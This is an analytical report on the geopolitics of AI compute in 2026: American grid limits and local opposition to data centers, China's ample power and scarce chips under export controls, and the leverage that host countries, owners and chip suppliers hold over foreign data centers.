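The total is between 48 and 80 GW, depending on which gas list is used. AI demand would grow by about 28 GW in the lower forecast and 78 GW in the higher one. The United States could meet the lower forecast fairly comfortably, but the higher one would take almost everything on the longer list and leave almost nothing for new factories or for replacing old coal plants. Plant owners have postponed many coal closures, which helps for now, but 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

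Batteries and flexible demand could fill part of a shortfall. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* notes that coal plants and large gas plants ran at only 50–55% of capacity over the past decade, which leaves plenty of energy available outside peak hours. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a blog post, puts large American capacity additions in 2025 at 53 GW in total, including storage. But additional solar helps less each year. Works in Progress reports that between 2020 and 2025 the price of power in Texas at 1 pm fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the most expensive hour.

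### Has power limited American growth?

CSIS argued in early 2025 that electricity was the tightest limit on American AI. Hyperscalers could not get enough power for the chips they already owned, and the country had effectively no spare capacity at peak times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the American lead is fragile because grid limits and permitting rules are tightening and political opposition is growing. A Wall Street analyst told them that any site with power would find customers, whatever the power cost.

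Anson Ho and colleagues took the opposite side in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that a company that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. American power generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, so the record is little evidence of how fast supply could grow. Supply has grown quickly before, with companies building more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS.

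The Carnegie model supports Epoch AI on cost. Electricity costs the American site less than 5% of its revenue, and the investment firm New Street Research estimates that servers and chips lose about seven times the electricity bill in value each year. Both sides therefore agree that AI companies will pay almost any price for power. They disagree about how much sooner money can get them that power when turbines are sold out for years and permits are uncertain.

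So far, Epoch AI's prediction has held up better for the United States as a whole, where power shortages have not pushed frontier training abroad. The American share of new compute was still rising in the first half of 2026, and the largest sites under construction are all in the United States.

CSIS correctly predicted that training sites, which do not need to be near users, would leave crowded markets such as Northern Virginia for states with faster access to power, and it named Louisiana and Mississippi. It also expected a rush to gas power and a long wait for turbines. Shortages have delayed individual projects, including Stargate Abilene. American growth might have been even faster with more power, but chips were also scarce, so it is hard to say how much faster.

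### Opposition near the sites

Money is less effective against local opposition, and the gas plants that companies build to save time can increase that opposition. In March 2026, the polling organisation Gallup asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents were opposed and 27% were in favour, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

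Other surveys give lower figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. It found that 61% somewhat or strongly opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. In an August poll by the research firm Public First, 46% were opposed and 26% in favour, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Data centers had the least support of the ten kinds of development in that poll.

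The level of opposition depends on the question. None of the four answers Gallup published was neutral, while more than a quarter of Public First's respondents took neither side. The rise in opposition that Annenberg found is more informative than any single percentage because it comes from one series of surveys. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) also reports that support has fallen sharply since 2025.

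Many opponents worry about electricity bills, and the evidence on bills has become less favourable to data centers. Wholesale power prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that data centers caused up to a quarter of that rise. Some analysts instead blame the regional grid operator's poor forecasts, and prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers.

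*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which covers new data centers needing more than 50 MW. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict data centers. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

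These measures had little effect on frontier training because none of the largest sites is in New York or Maine. Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus* cites an earlier count by Data Center Watch of at least 16 projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. Together they were worth $64 billion, less than the projected cost of Fairwater Wisconsin alone.

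### After the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections brought the dispute to Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which contain three of the five largest AI data centers: Stargate Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta. Democrats took all three governorships from Republicans, according to the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Voters also approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts.

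Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined the public positions of 34 newly elected governors and found that 94% supported regulation or restrictions, including 35% who supported bans or moratoria. Among 393 members of Congress elected, 78% supported regulation or restrictions, but only 16% wanted a ban or moratorium at any level of government. A national moratorium therefore looks unlikely, and President Trump could block one. Regulation that makes developers pay and disclose more has much broader support.

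Voters' opposition to data centers may also affect elections less than the polls suggest. About three-quarters of voters in the Associated Press survey opposed a new data center in their community, but only about a quarter called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress. Governors may be able to accept projects in return for payments, new power plants or limits on water use.

Several proposals would directly affect the speed or cost of building:

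- **New Mexico:** Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large data centers on her first day in office. Legislators are considering a moratorium that could last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A pause on new projects might not stop Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus already under construction there.
- **Wisconsin:** Governor-elect David Crowley supports a moratorium and wants to abolish the sales tax exemption for data centers. Microsoft still has most of Fairwater Wisconsin to build.
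- **Arizona:** Democrats plan to take up a moratorium in January. Boan, in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*, reports that the state had already approved a three-year pause in tax breaks, but officials accepted 107 applications before it took effect.
- **Texas:** Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has said she would block a data center permit if the project was a bad deal for Texans or residents had no say. That is narrower than the general moratorium that other reports say she promised.

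In the Carnegie model, an 18-month delay costs a 100 MW site $877 million, and losing state tax incentives costs another $338 million. If both happened nationwide, the United States would fall well behind Finland, Canada and India. State rules are more likely to move projects to other states first. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects the elections to divide the country into areas that accept new data centers and areas that do not. The Associated Press found more support for local data centers in Louisiana, Mississippi, Wyoming and West Virginia, though most voters there still opposed them.

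Moving elsewhere will be harder if the most important states all become restrictive. CSIS expected nine states to have 70% of American data center capacity by 2030, including 34% in Texas and Virginia. Texas matters most because it combines land, gas and a comparatively fast grid. A long halt there would rule out a state that Carnegie's 24-month American timeline partly depends on.

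## China has ample electricity and too few advanced chips

China has the opposite problem from the United States. It can supply power to new data centers quickly, but it cannot get enough advanced chips to fill them.

China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024 and is adding capacity much faster. It added 434 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025, according to NineTwoThree, a company blog, while the United States added 53 GW from all sources. If the new Chinese plants produce an average of a fifth of their rated capacity, they supply about 87 GW, nearly three times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

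The United States has a large lead over China in AI chips and spending. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce chips equivalent to about 23 million H100s in 2026, while Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, produces the equivalent of 880,000, or less than 4% as much. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its share of Nvidia's output is only 6%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

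### Data centers in the energy-rich west

Most of China's technology companies and their customers are in the east, while much of its wind, sunshine and spare land is in the north and west. High-voltage lines carry some of the power to the coast. Since 2022, a government programme called East Data, West Computing has encouraged companies to build data centers near the power and send the data there by optical fibre. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the programme's target as 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025 and counts 633 large data centers in the programme's first year.

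Developers plan almost 90 data centers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with fewer than two million people, and most of one large industrial park there was built in just two years, according to a CNN report cited in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. CNN found none of the public opposition that American projects face.

At the same city's Galaxy campus, the wind turbine maker Envision completed the first 120 MW in less than a year, at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* attributes these figures to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Envision's 420 MW of wind farms should run at 35–40% of capacity and supply an average of 147–168 MW, or 61–70% of the 240 MW that the first two phases will need. Batteries would cover short lulls, and other sources would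 supply the rest.

Distance matters little for chatbots, because sending a request 1,000 km and back through fibre adds about ten milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice. It also does not slow a training run that stays at one western site. It matters more for services that must respond almost instantly and for training runs that combine several sites. China's long-distance test network connects 40 cities across 1,243 miles. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, relays the unconfirmed claim that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center.

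Idle capacity is harder to measure. Racks in the Horinger New Area, a data center zone in Inner Mongolia, are reportedly about 76% occupied, but that figure does not show how heavily the installed chips are used. A programme that can build data halls faster than chip makers can supply them risks leaving some empty.

### Horinger compared with Colossus 2

Huawei's own campus at Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, although Huawei's Wuhu site and the company VNET's site at Ulanqab may be slightly larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they estimated its capacity from satellite images:

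1. Only four finished buildings have enough cooling equipment for AI chips. The equipment could support 286 MW of IT power.
2. Three of the four were running by August 2026. Blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that they were turning.
3. Epoch AI multiplies capacity by the 76% rack occupancy, which gives about 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three in use.
4. Huawei's sales four months before each building opened suggest that the three contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
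5. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the total is about 81,000 H100e.

The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The power estimate has some independent support, since the site's substation can supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
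| IT power (MW) | 170 | 1,246 |
| H100e per MW | 476 | 1,184 |

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, based on an earlier estimate of 1,112,000 H100e for the American site. The newer estimate lowers that share to 5.5%, and even the top of Horinger's range is below 10%.

To match Colossus 2 with its present chips, Horinger would need about 3,100 MW of IT power (1,475,000 / 476), two and a half times as much as Colossus 2 has. China could probably supply that, since the Galaxy campus alone should reach 800 MW by the end of 2027. But Huawei would also have to supply about 1.9 million 910C chips, more than twice the 907,000 it had sold by the end of March 2026.

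Horinger's next building is not projected to improve the site's ratio of computing power to electricity. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028, or about 400 H100e per megawatt. The new building will use the Ascend 950DT, which counts as half an H100. Comparing it with the older 910C is a little unfair to the 950DT, because the 910C lacks the 8-bit format and Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed instead.

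### What cheap power can make up for

Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue at the American site in the Carnegie model. Chips like Horinger's would use two and a half times as much electricity for the same work, which would cost at most about 12% of revenue at American prices and less where power is cheaper.

Cheap power also lets Huawei make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips to provide about 290 H100e, while Nvidia's 72-chip rack provides about 180. At the rates for the two sites above, the Huawei system uses around 610 kW and the Nvidia rack about 150 kW, so Huawei gets 1.6 times the compute for four times the power.

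Larger systems are harder to use well. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips, but traffic between distant chips shares links that may become congested. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture* describes a design that could eventually connect a million chips. A million 950DTs would provide about 500,000 H100e, a third of the compute at Colossus 2. That many chips would equal two-thirds of Huawei's likely production in 2026.

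The chip shortage also means China can use very little of its surplus electricity for AI. At Horinger's rate of power use, Huawei's entire 2026 chip output would need about 1.8 GW of IT power, roughly 2% of the average supply from one year's new wind and solar plants. At Colossus 2's rate, Nvidia's output would need about 19 GW.

### Why Huawei cannot make enough chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. Export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods to certain countries, restrict China's access to both components and to the machines that make them.

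Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) reported that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei has since made its dies smaller, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

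Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share this year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
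| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is probably low because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's units. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's, but would cost more than $40 billion a year. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

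### Licensed Nvidia chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker versions, the A800 and H800. The United States restricted those a year later, and Nvidia then introduced the much weaker H20, which Nvidia sold until April 2025.

President Trump reversed course in December 2025 and said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. A rule published in January 2026 introduced case-by-case licences. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The US government also charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country.

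Beijing then became the main obstacle. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Those chips have more than seven times the compute of Horinger and about two-thirds as much as Huawei's whole 2026 output. Part of China's shortage therefore results from its own government's choice to protect domestic chip makers.

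Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Licences are still possible in principle.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have filled much of the gap by other means. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the sources, excluding the H200s:

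| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

An official Chinese speech reportedly put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, roughly consistent with the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's first three rows.

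The smuggling estimate is much weaker. It starts from a think tank's estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk first estimated 240,000 H100e, then raised this to 312,000 after news of a single alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025 falls well inside ChinaTalk's range. Both estimates indicate that smuggling matters, but neither shows whether it is as large as Huawei's production or a fraction of it.

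Estimates of the share of China's compute that is rented also vary. ChinaTalk's table implies about 36%, while its later estimate for November 2026 was about a fifth. An IFP analysis cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* gives 24%, with another 22% smuggled. Many of the rented chips are in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with China. That seems wrong, because the chips in a training run need to be close to each other, not to the developer. Chinese labs have trained models in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

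A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Sites that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold for "significant" compute is the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips need little more than 1 MW, so the rule covers far more than frontier training.

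The effects appeared within weeks. The Chinese developer Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next main model, and its competitor Moonshot AI warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia hardware budget to Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Enforcement is still uncertain, and some Chinese companies are looking to rent data centers in the United States and Europe through firms without obvious ties to China. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

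### Who gains from time

Supporters of export controls believe the American lead is safe as long as China is short of advanced chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the shortage will get worse because China's demand for compute is growing fast. It estimates that three million H200s in one year would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The November delays support this view.

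But a large lead in compute produces a much smaller lead in models. An IFP analysis cited by Heffernan found that about 16 times as much training compute should put American developers 13 months ahead, but that Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models. The case for controls will look much stronger if Chinese models fall more than a year behind during 2027. If the gap stays near six months, the chip shortage is slowing Chinese developers less than supporters of the controls hope.

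Others expect China's electricity to become decisive later. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines and American developers may be short of power. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, the chips Huawei produces in 2030 would need 25–38 GW of power at Horinger's efficiency. China could plausibly connect that much in a year, while the United States would struggle to do so.

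Better chips also save electricity, which weakens the argument that ample power gives China an advantage. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. If that holds in practice, the United States can keep adding computing capacity with far less new power than it would need at the efficiency of today's sites. A working Chinese lithography machine, or large numbers of Nvidia chips sitting in American warehouses for lack of electricity, would be good evidence for a Chinese advantage.

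The controls may also speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. Korea JoongAng Daily says they could strengthen Huawei as a competitor to Nvidia. The argument is most convincing for software. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It is now reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on tens of thousands of specialised chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* says the chips were probably Chinese, but that completing the run does not show it was cheap or efficient. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* puts Meituan's domestic cluster at 50,000 chips. If they were 910Cs, they would have less than 3% of the compute at Colossus 2.

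More customers will help Huawei fix its software but cannot quickly increase its output, because Chinese chip makers already have more orders than they can fill. Beijing was already holding back H200s before the November rule, so some of the shift would have happened anyway. The strongest evidence for this argument would be a near-frontier V5 trained mainly on Huawei chips, together with Chinese HBM production growing faster than analysts expect.

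A fourth view is that the largest clusters matter less than efficient models that many people use. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that efficient Chinese models and domestic chips could move the centre of AI development towards China. Chinese models are often the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Foreign users can download open models and run them on their own hardware, so wide adoption need not use up China's scarce chips.

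Huawei's chips are also more competitive for inference than for training, because memory speed matters more for inference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, although it is far behind in computation per dollar. However, free downloads of Chinese models bring in little money for the next training run, and efficient methods also help developers with large clusters. The view that Chinese developers can compete without the most capable models would gain support if they kept their users while falling further behind the best American models. It would lose support if customers moved to the more capable models for their most valuable work.

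## What power a data center gives to its host, its owner and its chip supplier

Chinese companies that rent American chips in Malaysia may lose access to them because of a rule made in Washington. Three parties have power over a foreign-owned data center: the country that hosts it, the company that owns the hardware, and the government of the country that supplies the chips. The host can shut down a site at any time, but it cannot keep the site useful for long without the other two.

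### A Google project in Finland

In September 2026 Google announced a $15 billion investment in Finland that includes three data centers, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*. Two governments have opposed parts of it. Finnish regulators found that Google had started work without the required environmental assessments. It had cleared 330 hectares of forest at one site, according to Eurasia Review's opinion article *Technology Injunctions*. On 20 November President Trump said his administration would not let a Finnish project go ahead, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026).

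If the Finnish sites open, each party will have several ways to put pressure on the others. The timings below are rough estimates:

| Party | Power | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Inspect the site or demand records | Days or weeks under existing law | Gives information, not control |
| Host state | Cut off electricity | At once | Deters future investors |
| Host state | Impose new taxes or rules | Months or years | Companies can build the next site elsewhere |
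| Host state | Seize the site | At once | The state still needs foreign parts, software and skills |
| Owner | Move work, withhold models or stop updates | Hours to weeks | Needs spare chips elsewhere |
| Owner | Replace the site | Years | Needs land and power in another place |
| Supplier's government | Refuse new chips, parts or software | At once for new orders, years for the whole site | Installed chips keep working |
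| Supplier's government | Restrict the use of installed chips | Months | Hard to enforce abroad |

Several European governments have already used their control of electricity to restrict data centers. Ireland's grid operator blocked new data center connections around Dublin from 2021 to December 2025, and new sites there must now supply their own power, according to CNA's *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom*. Norway has paused grid reservations for new data centers, and the pause could last until August 2027. Foreign companies own 90% of the country's data center capacity, according to *Норвегия приостановила приём заявок на подключение новых ЦОД к энергосети* on the Russian technology site ServerNews. In Denmark, four-fifths of members of parliament backed a plan to move the big American technology companies to the back of the queue for grid connections, according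 to ServerNews' *Дания готовит план экстренного ограничения развития ЦОД*.

All three measures apply to sites still waiting for a connection. Cutting off a running site would be faster and more damaging, but it would also scare off other investors. Size limits have proved easier to avoid. The Netherlands restricts very large data centers to two locations, but in January 2026 Microsoft won approval outside those areas for a project split into three towers, each just small enough to be exempt.

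Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can regulate and negotiate more easily with a company that has already invested in its territory. This argument holds for the buildings and the grid connection, which cannot be moved. But most of the money goes into computing equipment, and a company can ship that elsewhere or install its replacements in another country. The host therefore has less power over the company than one would expect from the total investment.

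A government can require disclosure at little cost and without putting a data center at risk. Norway set up a national register of data centers in 2025. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

The owner can act fastest through its control of the models. Google could move its users to other sites, or leave an old model running in Finland and stop updating it. A Finnish government that seized the buildings would have working chips but no automatic right to the models, and it would depend on foreign suppliers for spare parts.

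Owners can also use their choice of next site as a bargaining tool. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data center investment in Malaysia the day after the American midterm elections. It also reports that Anthropic's stock market filing discusses building abroad to reduce its concentration in the United States.

The supplier's government can set conditions that last beyond the sale. During the Cold War, the United States allowed sales of supercomputers to the Soviet Union only for weather forecasting and required the Soviets to accept permanent foreign monitors, according to OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war* (2024). Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, chips already installed in a foreign data center can need a new American licence if the data center starts renting enough computing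 power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The legal basis for this is open to challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new rule appears to expand the department's authority to cover services that non-American companies provide. American officials' practical threat against a data center in Malaysia is to refuse its next order of chips, since they cannot switch it off. That threat matters a great deal to an owner that has to replace its hardware every few years.

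### Location, ownership and chip origin

Governments often speak of "compute sovereignty", usually meaning control over the computing capacity their country depends on. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide it into three parts: how much AI compute is located in a country, where the data center's owner is from, and where the chip vendor is from.

Two projects in the Finnish town of Kajaani share a host country and depend on American chip vendors, but they have different owners. Google, an American company that buys or designs American chips, plans to build a data center there. Kajaani already has LUMI, a supercomputer with 11,912 processors from the American company AMD. LUMI belongs to a European public body, so Europeans decide who uses it.

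The same Oxford researchers had earlier mapped territory alone. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, recorded the AI chips that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered in each of their cloud regions (groups of linked data centers) in October 2023. They sorted countries into three groups:

- **Compute North:** 17 countries, including the United States and China, offered chips suited to training, meaning Nvidia's A100 or H100.
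- **Compute South:** 13 countries offered only older chips, better suited to inference.
- **Compute Desert:** all other countries had no AI chips from these companies.

These groups are now out of date. Malaysia was in the Compute South and now has the largest known site outside the United States. Finland and the United Arab Emirates were both in the Compute Desert. Finland's placement also shows a limit of the method, which excluded LUMI because it is not a commercial cloud.

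The 2025 follow-up study covered nine cloud companies, three of them European. It found AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those countries, 24 had chips suited to training and nine had only chips suited to inference. Some of the change since 2023 comes from including more companies.

Neither study counted the chips in each region. In 2023 China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States (27 to 22), although the United States had far more computing capacity. The OECD's *AI compute* uses newer data but has the same problem, because it rates a location as suitable for training if it offers even one type of sufficiently capable chip, such as the A100 from 2020. These maps show where a government has AI chips to regulate, but not whether anyone could train a frontier model there.

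American companies run 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 of the 132 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of those run by American companies are in other countries.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from investment data in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value. The real share of value could be much higher, because they could not identify the operator for 36% of it. Without the unidentified projects, the American share would be 75%. Their data end in 2024, so they miss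 most of the recent building boom.

A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its own companies do abroad, so an American-owned data center in another country can be subject to both countries' laws. Finland and the United States, for example, could give Google conflicting orders about the same data center. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement seek data that American companies hold in other countries. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates.

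Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries are sovereign by the Oxford researchers' strictest test, which requires local data centers and local cloud companies. Almost no country passes if the chips must be local too, because Nvidia designs most of them and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes the "sovereign" services that American companies such as Microsoft and Amazon now sell. These services give customers more control over their data and infrastructure, but the customers still depend on an American company.

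### Could hosts act like oil producers?

Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that computing hosts could gain outsized influence like that of oil producers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a more specific comparison with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that coordinates production to influence prices. They argue that a bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that compute offline.

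Compute differs from oil in ways that weaken this argument. A country that pumps less oil can sell the rest later, but an hour of unused computing is lost. Data centers also need new foreign chips every four years, and oil fields do not. The world's 8-bit compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued and a country with 10% of the total could get no new chips, its share would fall to about 1.5% in two years, even if every old chip kept working.

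At the same growth rate, the rest of the world could also replace a loss of 10% of the world's compute with new chips in about five weeks. The users who lose access would wait longer, because other customers have already ordered most of those chips and a replacement site needs power. Z.ai's delays after the November rule suggest that losing rented capacity can hurt a developer within weeks.

A shutdown would also cost the host less than an oil embargo costs an oil exporter. At the prices in the Carnegie model, a 1 GW site earns nearly $2 billion a month at first. Most of that goes to the owner, so the host would lose mainly taxes and future investment. A government in a serious dispute might accept that loss, which makes the threat of a shutdown more believable.

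Hosts could therefore use a shutdown to cause a short, sharp disruption, but they would struggle to hold back supply for years as OPEC can. Only the United States has a dominant share of the world's AI compute, and all countries other than the United States and China have less than a fifth combined.

Taiwan has a different and more lasting kind of power. If its chip factories stopped, existing data centers would keep running, and users might notice little in the first week. After a year, however, the world would have about 60% less compute than it would otherwise have had, assuming that Taiwan makes every AI chip, which is a slight simplification. No data center host outside the United States could cause a loss that large.

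### Risks for the owner's country

American analysts worry that data centers abroad could give other governments leverage over American AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) describes three such risks, in addition to physical attack.

The first risk is theft, which is the most urgent of the three because nobody can take back a stolen model. A frontier data center holds chips, software, training data and the model's parameters. A thief does not need to carry away any hardware, since the parameters of a trillion-parameter model fill only about 2 terabytes. Spies and dishonest employees can also steal from sites in the United States, and Brookings has not yet estimated how much a foreign location adds to the danger.

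A host government may be able to achieve a similar result without a break-in by using its legal authority to order a company to hand over data or change how it operates. Brookings notes that even close allies have laws and intelligence services that do not always serve American interests. Guards and encryption do not remove this risk if the company must either obey the order or leave the country.

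American dependence on foreign hosts would take longer to develop. If many American training clusters were abroad, hosts could use them as leverage in a dispute, and moving them would be slow and expensive. Brookings compares this with the dependence on Taiwan for chips, but thinks data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. The danger looks distant for the United States as a whole, because most new compute still goes there. A single developer could become dependent much sooner. If it relied on a foreign site as much as Anthropic relied on New Carlisle in 2025, the host would have considerable power over it.

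### The allies' fear of being cut off

For American allies, the current concentration of data centers in the United States is the bigger problem. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a country without its own compute could lose access to AI services in a crisis, including for its armed forces. It could not stockpile these services in advance.

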